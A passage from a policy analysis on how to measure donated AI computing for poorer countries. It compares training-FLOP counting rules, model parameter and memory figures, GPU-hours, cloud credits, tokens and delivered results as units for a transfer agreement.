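The example model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is above the Commission's marker but about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. The full year of donated computing on 1,000 H100s would just cross that threshold if the recipient used all of it to train one model, such as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens of text.

### What goes into the count

Developers now train models in more than one pass over text. They may use another model to generate extra training data, and may then train their own model further on examples or by trial and error. The rules differ on how much of this computation counts toward the total.

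| Use of compute | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Omitted | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Omitted | Not mentioned |
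| Experiments whose only product is a lesson for the developers | Omitted | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Omitted | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Omitted | Not mentioned |

The EU column combines the law's explanation, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, with the more detailed list in the guidelines. "Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. For models below the systemic-risk category, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. To decide whether a model belongs in that category, it uses the broader, cumulative count. Two parties who promised to follow "the EU definition" could therefore calculate different totals.

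**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving both out of the count. They said that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as the main training run, and that remeasuring compute each time would be impractical because developers all over the world repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The small share was a good argument then, but it has weakened as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

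When a developer builds existing parameters into a new model, the European Commission includes the compute behind those parameters in the new model's cumulative total. If a transfer agreement used the same rule, a sponsor could hand over an open-weight model that took 10^25 FLOP to train and claim to have met a 10^25 FLOP budget without providing any new compute. The agreement should therefore count only new operations that the sponsor provides for the recipient.

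Under a separate Commission test, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or training on another 5 trillion tokens, which is far more than almost any local adaptation would use.

**Synthetic data** is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, which can far exceed the compute used to train on the 10 that are kept. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the generator is the same size as the new model, generating ten tokens for each one kept takes 20 operations per parameter, and training on the kept token adds six. The total of 26 is more than four times what the simple formula gives.

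The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. This exemption would suit transfers poorly, because it could exclude one of a sponsor's more useful contributions. A sponsor might use a great deal of compute to produce good training text in a language with little of it online, then publish the text, and none of that compute would be counted.

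In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission's count omits the compute used to train the teacher. New York's original law instead covered the student however much compute its own training used, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

A regulator may see a loophole if a FLOP count leaves out the computation used to train a teacher model. But a recipient country with access to a strong teacher can get a better model out of the same budget, so a sponsor who provides that access is giving something valuable that the count does not include.

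A reward model grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training one can take substantial compute, which the Commission leaves out of its count. A recipient that plans to build its own reward model would need a compute allowance on top of the legal count.

**Failed experiments and abandoned runs.** The Commission does not count compute that only taught the developers something, including failed experiments whose results they discard. By the same logic, an abandoned training run would not count if none of its parameters reach the finished model. This may be the most important omission for a team training its first large model. A budget of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for one run on 15 trillion tokens if nothing goes wrong. If the team spends a quarter of the budget on trials and restarts, the rest covers about 11 trillion tokens.

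Recalculating results to save memory causes a smaller shortfall of the same kind. When chips are short of memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them adds two operations to the usual six, so the chips do a third more work than the Commission counts. A sponsor who uses the Commission's figure to book chip time will therefore book too little.

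### Does a FLOP always buy the same ability?

Counting rules matter more when operations differ in how much they improve a model. Writers from Epoch AI, a research group, and Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this is now the case. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the main training run took 90% to 99% of the total compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Since then, developers have relied more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and "reasoning training", which teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers.

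Their main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test. They estimate that the reasoning training behind these gains took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's main training run. They think the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute to extend that run.

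The 10% is a best guess, since OpenAI had not published the figure or confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of extra training from that of the additional compute o1-high uses on each answer. In the other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the main training run. That share is larger than the one estimated for o1, but the improvement is still very good for the compute used.

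Distillation can further reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI and its co-authors also cite Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the main training budget, though they call that an extreme case. They doubt that regulators could solve these problems by raising or lowering a threshold, because nobody yet understands well how the different uses of compute combine.

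Two countries could receive the same amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, and get very different results. One might train a model from scratch and end up with something well behind what anyone can download for free. The other might start from a good open-weight model and use its compute for reasoning training in subjects it cares about. I would expect the second country to be much better off.

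Epoch AI and its co-authors do not conclude that governments should abandon the measure, and they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest budgets. Developers decide roughly how much training compute to use in advance, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. A threshold can therefore help a regulator decide which models deserve scrutiny, even if it predicts their abilities poorly. Epoch AI and its co-authors warn that a threshold could become less useful for this too, if the compute that regulators count keeps shrinking as a share of what makes models capable.

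That defence is reasonable for regulation, where a closer examination can follow. It is less useful to a sponsor, because a recipient whose budget turns out too small does not get a second review.

### Countries that mostly run models

A country that reuses existing models, as the United Nations expects countries at the lowest tier to do, needs very little training compute. Adapting the 8-billion-parameter model to a local language with 50 billion tokens of text would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/300 of the compute used to train it originally. This would take 1,000 H100s under two hours at 35% utilisation.

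Running the model for the public is a much longer job. Suppose 10 million people use it, and each accounts for 2,000 tokens a day, including both what they write and what they get back. At two operations per parameter for each token, the service needs:

10^7 × 2,000 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP a day

At that rate, the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the model would run the service for 2,250 days, or just over six years. But a sponsor could deliver all of that computation in 24 days on 1,000 chips, after which there would be no computing power left to run the service.

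The country needs a modest number of chips that stay available for years. Memory limits often keep utilisation low in inference. At 10% utilisation, the service needs about 37 H100s on average, and about 110 if traffic at the busiest hour is three times the average. Six years of this service would take about 3.5 times as many GPU-hours as the training run, for the same number of operations. A total in FLOP shows neither the number of chips needed nor the extra GPU-hours, because it has no daily rate and treats operations in training and inference as equal.

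For reasoning models, training compute is an even less complete measure of the compute a country needs. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs about twenty times as much inference compute as one that replies in 500, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Part of o1-high's improvement came from this longer reasoning, and users have to supply the compute for it again with every question. A country that received the model but had only enough compute for short answers would lose some of the benefit.

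A model's performance also depends on the tools it can use. Epoch AI and its co-authors note that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools, without any additional training. They also cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives a model access to outside tools and databases. Two ministries could run the same model, with the same training compute, and get quite different service because only one has connected it to a search engine and its own records.

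A training budget makes most sense for a country that plans to build a particular model and has the data and engineers to do it. The parties can then calculate the budget from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and add an allowance for failed runs. A country that will download a model and adapt it needs a training budget close to zero, which a sponsor could meet quickly without providing any chips to run the model for the public.

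## Counting the size of the model

A country that will mostly run existing models could ask its sponsor for a model instead of a training budget. The United Nations report gives two reasons to expect this. Building a large model from scratch is slow and costly, and ready-made commercial models often have high licence fees. Open and shared models avoid both problems, because local developers can adapt them. A tier 0 country needs four capacities to reach tier 1: computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models.

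There are plenty of models to hand over. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which presents open-weight sharing as part of China's offer to the world and describes the Qwen and DeepSeek models as available everywhere "without geopolitical conditions". The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in the same week that 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* covered both events.

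Size is easy to establish for models like these. Developers usually publish the number of parameters, and anyone who has the file can check it. They disclose much less about training. Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models in *The novelty exposed* and found only one that gave all three of the training data mix, the number of tokens and the compute. For Kimi K3, the model page from NVIDIA (2026) gives the number of parameters but lists the amount of training text as "Undisclosed". An outsider can't calculate K3's training compute from that, but can do so for its predecessor because *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens.

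### From parameters to chips

The number of parameters also gives the recipient a minimum for the hardware it needs. Chips have to hold the whole model in memory to run it at a useful speed, and the memory follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, so it needs about:

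(2.8 × 10^12) × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Dividing 1,400 gigabytes by the H100's 80 gigabytes gives 17.5, so the model needs at least 18 H100s, not counting the working memory for users' conversations.

The actual file is somewhat larger. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Willison (2026), gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the parts that Moonshot left at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and the component that processes images. The average is about 4.5 bits per parameter.

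Twenty H100s would barely hold K3, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis. The donor's 1,000 H100s could hold 50 copies at 20 chips each, but only 15 at the recommended scale. H100s may also be unsuitable because they lack 4-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA lists only its newer Blackwell generation as supported hardware. NVIDIA tested the model on eight GB300s, each with more than three times the memory of an H100.

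If a sponsor promised Kimi K3 to a country with ten H100s, the country could store the model but not run it. The parties could work this out from the model's size before signing, but not from its training compute.

### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Unlike a dense model, it divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. According to Moonshot AI's official description of the model, *Kimi K3*, it selects 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%, for each token.

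Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts. Arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, at about two operations per parameter for each token. If the public chatbot in the earlier example used K3 instead of a dense model with 8 billion parameters, it would need 13 times as much arithmetic. A planner who used K3's total by mistake would expect 350 times as much.

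The table applies both calculations to K3 and four other open-weight models. Three are from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family built at a university in Abu Dhabi, and one is from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The "A" before a number in their names stands for "active".

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
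| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 208 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 24 billion | 758 GB | 190 GB | 47 billion |
| AliceAI 80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 160 GB | 40 GB | 6 billion |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 37 billion | 4.7 billion | 75 GB | 19 GB | 9 billion |
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) | 35 billion | 32 billion | 70 GB | 17 GB | 64 billion |

AliceAI needs more than twice the memory of the dense 32B model but less than a tenth of the arithmetic. If an agreement specified only "a model of at least 80 billion parameters", the recipient would not know whether it needed more memory, faster chips or both.

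It isn't clear whether total or active parameters are the better guide to ability. The last two models in the table were trained on the same data. The *K2-Horizon* team found that the 36B-A4B matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark with a seventh of the active parameters, which favours the total. *When Does Bigger Help?* (2026), a study of how well models organise the terms of a specialist field, compared a dense Qwen model of 27 billion parameters with one that has 122 billion in total and 10 billion active. The dense model was consistently better at assigning terms to categories, but the larger model did better on another task, scoring 24% and 23% in two fields against the dense model's 15% and 12%.

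Developers can also raise a model's total parameter count without raising its active count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers increased the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping active parameters at 33 billion. If a floor counted total parameters, a donor would get full credit for the extra experts, and the recipient would have to provide the memory for them.

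The active count can be hard to establish until the model's parameters are public. When Moonshot launched K3, about eleven days before it released the parameters, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated the active count at 50 billion. The actual number was more than twice that, although the total count was right from the start.

### Precision and rounded names

Models with the same number of parameters can take up very different amounts of memory. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and came as a 959-gigabyte file, which is close to 8 bits per parameter (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Moonshot's later K2 Thinking also has a trillion parameters but uses 4-bit numbers (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). K3, released after that, has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, but its file is only 1.6 times as large.

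Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits, but people often compress other models after training, which is called quantisation. One example is Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, a 3-bit copy of a model with 27 billion parameters. At exactly 3 bits each, the parameters would take up about 10 gigabytes, compared with 54 at 16 bits. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. A donor could deliver either the 3-bit or the 16-bit version and truthfully report 27 billion parameters.

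The size in a model's name may be a loose approximation. K2-Horizon 7B has 9.0 billion parameters, because the 7B excludes the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, its file is 18 gigabytes, which is too large for a 16-gigabyte graphics card. A model with 7 billion parameters would fit, since it would take up 14 gigabytes.

### The same budget can produce different sizes

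A parameter count also leaves out how many tokens the model was trained on. The 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the donor's 1,000 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 26 trillion tokens, or a model with about 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion.

A minimum stated in parameters would reward a team for training a larger model, even if it was no better. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their larger model, Gopher, but on more data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion, as Türkoğlu recounts in a history of the field.

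The larger model would also cost the recipient more to run. At 16 bits, 300 billion parameters need at least eight H100s and 70 billion need two. If both models are dense, each token takes more than four times as much arithmetic on the larger one.

### Where the law uses size

Two parts of the EU's AI Act use size to help classify models. Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers on the Act, states that models "with at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. A recital explains a law but creates no duties. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters as the first of seven criteria. The others are training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses and number of end-users.

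The Commission uses the Annex to decide case by case whether a model is among the most capable (Article 51, AI Act Service Desk). The Annex sets no minimum number of parameters. The article's automatic presumption that a model belongs in this group depends only on training compute, as do the current thresholds in California and New York.

When the European Commission turned the billion-parameter recital into a working test, it also chose training compute, so that one threshold could replace separate ones for size and training data. Some of the models it examined would be classified differently by parameter count than by compute. One has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the compute threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion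 tokens.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists much the same advantages of training compute as Heim and Koessler do. Model size is just as objective and predictable as compute, and it is much easier to verify for an open-weight model. But compute tracks performance more closely, and because large amounts cost millions of dollars, a compute threshold can spare universities and small companies. A developer could also stay under a size threshold by training a smaller model for longer.

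Sponsors have less reason to worry about evasion, because the recipient is not trying to avoid a rule and needs to know whether the model will fit on its machines. But if the programme sets a minimum model size, a donor might choose a large, lightly trained model because its size looks generous.

### Small models that match larger ones

In 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud reports that the model beat the company's previous open-weight flagship, which has 397 billion parameters, on every major coding benchmark. The table gives scores from the copy of Alibaba's results on Hugging Face for two tests in which models fix problems in real software.

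| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 76.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 75.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 73.4 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 52.0 | 35.7 |

The gap was wider, at 59.3 to 52.5, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*.

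This is a big improvement for a country with few chips, because at 16 bits Qwen3.6-27B fits on one H100, while the old flagship needs ten. The smaller model saves only memory. It does about 60% more arithmetic, because it uses 27 billion parameters for each token and the flagship used 17 billion. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, is slightly larger than Qwen3.6-27B but scores 25 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. A minimum of 30 billion parameters would therefore admit Gemma and exclude Qwen3.6-27B, which is better at programming.

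Coding is probably a favourable case for small models. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on medical questions. The larger models scored an average of 8.7 percentage points higher on multiple choice, and 13.4 points higher when the researchers removed the answer choices. Two of the larger models were closed and of undisclosed size. Replacing them with open-weight models of known size reduced the differences to 7.2 and 10.9 points, which were still statistically significant.

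In *When Does Bigger Help?*, models with fewer than 9 billion parameters scored below 9% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, and clear improvement began only at 27 billion. K2-Horizon's 375B model shows a similar split at a larger scale. It ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models, most of them larger, but lags on expert-level science.

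Size is therefore still somewhat useful for comparing models from the same developer and generation, especially if the recipient wants medical or scientific answers. It seems to be a poor guide across developers or years, judging by the coding scores.

### Naming the model instead

Instead of stating a size, the agreement could name a model and version, such as Kimi K3 as released on 27 July 2026. That would settle the total and active parameters, the precision and the training. The parties could also record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. The recipient would recalculate the checksum on delivery to confirm that it had the right file.

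For a single delivery, the model's name is a better unit than its size, provided the name is exact. "K2" alone could mean Kimi K2, K2-Horizon or A.X K2, which come from three different developers. "Qwen3-4B" is almost as ambiguous. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models of 4.0 billion parameters: the base model, a version that follows instructions, and a later release built on the same base. The *K2-Horizon* team published 380 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, and 23 compressed builds. Two of the advertised scores for its 7B model come from a later checkpoint that the team had trained to stop repeating itself, so a recipient would need that checkpoint to expect those scores.

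Naming the model works less well when the sponsor hosts it, because the recipient has no file to check and the sponsor may replace the model during the agreement. A clause that allows "the latest version" would not fully protect the recipient, since *When Does Bigger Help?* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outperformed three newer GPT-5.6 models on nearly every task. The clause should require any replacement to do at least as well as the original on the recipient's own work.

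Licences can also change between versions. Kimi K2's licence, which Willison quotes, required very large commercial products to display the model's name. K3 has its own licence, so a ministry's lawyers would have to read the new terms before the ministry upgraded.

Model names can't serve as a common measure for a whole programme, because nobody can add one Kimi K3 to two Qwens and compare the total with another donor's. The Global Fund would also find it awkward to write one company's product, Chinese or American, into a minimum meant for every country.

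The most serious objection to defining a transfer by the model's size or name arises when the model is free to download. A sponsor could promise 2.8 trillion parameters, or Kimi K3 by name, and keep that promise by sending a link, giving the recipient nothing it couldn't already get. If the sponsor also supplies 64 suitable chips to run the model, the chips are the transfer, and the model's name and size help to show whether 64 is enough.

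## Counting the access and results delivered

A country can receive 64 suitable chips and a free copy of Kimi K3 and still gain nothing if nobody there can run the machines or has a use for them. This is the main reason for counting what people can use or achieve. A sponsor who counts only deliveries also has little reason to find out whether anyone is using the chips.

India's experience gives the argument some support. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, pays private companies to offer GPUs to Indian startups, researchers and public bodies at a discount. It is not a transfer programme, because it serves India's own users, but it has had to deal with the same counting problem. By March 2026 it had 38,231 GPUs on offer, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). In October a senior official admitted that "there is not enough uptake of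 GPUs in India right now", as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported. The companies had asked to sell GPU time to customers abroad until Indian demand grew, and the government agreed. The GPU count will stay the same even if foreign customers end up using most of them.

The poorest countries would also score close to zero on a count of chips if, as the UN expects, they start with cloud services and very little hardware of their own.

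A programme could count access in GPU-hours, cloud credits or tokens, or it could count completed tasks and milestones.

### GPU-hours

The donor's 1,000 H100s, available for a full year, come to:

1,000 × 24 × 365 = 8,760,000 GPU-hours

If power cuts stop the cluster for a quarter of the year, as in the earlier example, a sponsor who promised this total still owes 2.19 million GPU-hours. That gives the sponsor a reason to pay for a generator or to put the chips somewhere with reliable power.

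GPU-hours also describe a public service better than total FLOP does. The chatbot in the earlier example needs about 110 H100s ready for its busiest hour. Keeping them on all year takes about 964,000 GPU-hours, even though they spend much of that time waiting for memory or users.

Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead* reports 4.98 million GPU-hours for Norway's national research computing in 2025. The gift is about 1.8 times that amount.

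Counting GPU-hours leaves the choice of chip to the provider. An official explaining India's latest bidding round gave the example of lowest bids of 168 rupees an hour for AMD's MI300X and 57 for Intel's Gaudi 2. One GPU-hour can evidently be worth about three times another, so an agreement has to name the chip or set a minimum speed and memory bandwidth.

A total in GPU-hours also doesn't set the timetable. A provider could supply 50,000 GPU-hours as 1,000 chips for 50 hours or as 23 chips for three months. A team with a training run to finish would usually prefer the 1,000 chips, while a ministry testing a small service needs the three months of access. The agreement should state how many chips the recipient can use at once and for how long.

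### Hours offered, awarded and used

A programme can report the GPU-hours it has available, the hours it has awarded to projects, or the hours those projects have used. These three figures can differ greatly.

India's 38,231 GPUs could supply about 335 million GPU-hours a year. By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All the GPUs together could supply that in about ten days. The comparison is rough, because companies added the chips gradually and the sanctioned total may leave out the 20 AI models that the government supports separately. Sanctioned hours are approved rather than used, so the 237 projects may have used fewer.

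The next round could widen the gap. India plans to add 10,000 GPUs, buy five years of time on them from the winning companies, and allocate it as people apply. At full availability, that is 438 million GPU-hours, or 47 times what the government has sanctioned so far. This arrangement deliberately protects the companies from weak demand. A transfer programme that did the same and counted the hours it had bought could report a large transfer before anyone had used them.

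Even "used" needs a definition, because cloud companies normally charge for a chip from the moment a customer reserves it, whether or not it does any work. A team that forgets to switch off its machines over a weekend will add idle hours to the total. Counting only the hours in which a job is running would exclude most of them.

### What existing schemes give each project

EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and European governments jointly fund supercomputers, is the nearest thing to an international pool of AI computing. It describes its offers to companies in *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*. The amounts for its science programme come from IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation at a Czech supercomputing centre. The presentation also lists a fixed allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours, which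 appears to be the Playground amount.

| EuroHPC offer | Intended users | Amount per project | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months |
| Large Scale | Developers of large models and applications | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 1 year |
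| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months |

India's 237 projects average about 39,000 GPU-hours each, which would fit into the Fast Lane.

The last row of the table uses a different unit, the node-hour. A node is a server that usually holds several GPUs, so 90,000 node-hours is 360,000 GPU-hours with four GPUs per server and 720,000 with eight. In either case, an agreement that lists the figure as 90,000 GPU-hours would cut the compute provided by at least three-quarters.

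An award doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available when a team wants it. EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* warns applicants that high demand may limit the availability of some parts of its systems. But GPU-hours also understate what beginners receive. Playground users get access within two working days and guidance from the centre that hosts them, and Fast Lane users get expert support. A small team may gain more from a week with an engineer who knows the machine than from another thousand GPU-hours.

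*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes the NAIRR pilot in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain as efforts to provide world-class compute to domestic researchers. As designed, neither provides any hours to users abroad. The study also found that most public computing schemes mainly serve researchers. A sponsor who copied their eligibility rules could exclude a health ministry that wants to run a service, even though public services are one of the UN's main reasons for proposing a minimum.

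### Cloud credits

The table shows how much the monetary value of the 8.76 million GPU-hours depends on whose price the parties use. It uses an assumed exchange rate of 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Price of one H100 for one hour | Cost of the 1,000-chip year |
|---|---|
| 92 rupees, a price India's government gave parliament | $9.0 million |
| About 140 rupees, the lowest bid in India's auctions | $13.6 million |
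| $2, for illustration | $17.5 million |
| $4, for illustration | $35.0 million |

The first price comes from The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* and may be what users pay after the subsidy. The second comes from Business Standard, whose sources say commercial prices have to be higher than these bids. Each extra dollar an hour adds $8.76 million to the bill. Even at the Indian bid price, one year of this computing would cost more than the $11 million each vulnerable country would get if a $1 billion Global Fund were divided evenly.

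Credits give the recipient more choice than a fixed number of GPU-hours. A team can spend them on newer chips, storage or a ready-made AI service. Officials can also add up credits from several donors, which is difficult with hours on different chips.

The dollar value of credits is a weak measure because the provider usually sets the prices. Credits worth $10 million buy 5 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour but only 2.5 million at $4. If a cloud company values its gift at list price while its regular customers negotiate large discounts, the gift looks bigger than it is. The United Nations report suggests that companies could charge only what a service costs them, or at least less than the usual price, and gain new markets and local talent in return. A company that sells at cost gives up some profit but doesn't donate the full value of the service. To protect the recipient, the agreement could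 fix the price list on the day of signing or guarantee a minimum number of GPU-hours.

Subsidised compute can also be overcounted. Indian users pay about 65 rupees per GPU-hour on average, according to IANS, while the average lowest bid was nearly 115 rupees. If the government covers the difference, it pays about 43% of the cost. A sponsor that paid this share but reported every subsidised hour as a gift would claim more than twice its real contribution.

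Credits can also benefit the provider more than the recipient. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers for commercial cloud services may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. The concern is stronger for transfer programmes, because a donor government could spend its whole aid budget with its own country's cloud companies.

Sums of money are even harder to interpret when they cover more than computing. Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 have a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya, which includes an innovation lab in Nairobi meant to support local organisations that develop AI services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes the initiative among its examples. But a Kenyan developer can't tell from the $1 billion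 figure how much chip time, if any, is available.

### Tokens

If the sponsor hosts the model, it can promise tokens instead of machines. The sponsor then has to supply enough chips and keep them in use, and the recipient doesn't need to understand the hardware. The chatbot for 10 million people would need 20 billion tokens a day, or 7.3 trillion a year.

That number means little until the parties name the model. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 for a million tokens read plus a million written, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At that price, 7.3 trillion tokens, split equally between reading and writing, would have cost about $66 million. Running the much smaller 8-billion-parameter model on 110 H100s costs about $1.5 million a year at the Indian bid price. Token prices have since fallen, but a provider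 that may choose any model can still pick one that is far cheaper to supply than others.

The length of the answers matters too. A million tokens cover 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each, but fewer than 100 answers from the reasoning model in the earlier example if the provider charges for the model's reasoning tokens.

Two countries with equal token allowances could get very different amounts of service if they use different languages. Developers build the rules that split text into tokens mostly from English and a few other widely used languages, so the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in a language that is rare online. The country whose language is rarer online, which is probably the poorer one, would get less. To correct for this, a programme could translate a standard set of documents into each national language and count the tokens in each version.

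An annual total also doesn't specify how fast the recipient can use the model, so an agreement needs a minimum rate as well. In January 2025 Google limited free use of one of its models to 50 requests a day and 32,000 tokens a minute. The chatbot needs almost 14 million tokens a minute on average, and about three times that at its busiest.

### Who controls the machines

Governments with leading AI companies want to accumulate chips and, in some cases, to control who gets them. Dennis and colleagues think this will often make them unwilling to buy chips for other states. To get around this, they suggest subsidies for particular developers and a shared pool of computing.

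A compute pool would work like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries pay for equipment that none could easily afford alone. The members would agree with the intended users on who may apply, for example by location or by whether the work benefits poorer countries. Pooled compute is easy to count more than once. If ten countries share 1,000 H100s and each reports the whole cluster as its own, their combined total will be 10,000. Counting the GPU-hours awarded to each country avoids this.

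Subsidies could cover either chip purchases or cloud services. GovAI argues for the cloud because recipients avoid "large and illiquid hardware investments" and can use more or less computing as their needs change. A ministry that buys 1,000 chips and later finds it needs 200 may struggle to sell the rest. The owner also bears the loss in value as the chips age. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that a chip is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. He uses this to argue for spending on data instead, but it is also a reason to rent.

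The objection to remote access is that the provider can withdraw it. GovAI's report treats this as a serious risk to self-determination, a country's ability to develop, use and regulate technology as it chooses. A country that builds its public services around promised access and then loses it may be more vulnerable than if it had never had it. The provider can also attach conditions, such as a ban on building competing models or a requirement to use only the provider's cloud. Once the country depends on the service, the provider's government could threaten to cut it off to win an unrelated concession. Davies and Vipra similarly conclude that vouchers can't give a country control over its own AI.

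The point about illiquid hardware is a good answer on cost but not on control. Whether cost or control matters more depends on the job. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes 24 days on 1,000 chips, or 576,000 GPU-hours. Renting seems clearly better for that, because the recipient can save copies during training and keep the finished model. A health advice line has to work every day for years, so losing access would do much more harm. A country could rent chips for the training run and own the 110 or so that the advice line needs at its busiest, if it can power and repair them.

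A count of GPU-hours doesn't distinguish guaranteed access from revocable access. Dennis and colleagues say that sharing schemes will probably need commitment and accountability mechanisms. In an agreement, the provider could promise a year's notice before ending the service, let users export their data and adapted models, and set aside money for a replacement supplier. If the sponsor can stop the service at any time, it would be more honest to count only the hours already delivered.

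### Completed tasks and milestones

A sponsor could go further and promise results. In the simplest version, the provider does the work itself, such as translating a million pages of medical guidance. The recipient doesn't have to worry about chips, tokens or utilisation, and the provider bears the cost if it chooses an inefficient method. But the provider has a reason to use the cheapest model that passes inspection. When the contract ends, the country has the translations but no one who knows how to produce more, so the programme could be excellent value as aid without building any capacity.

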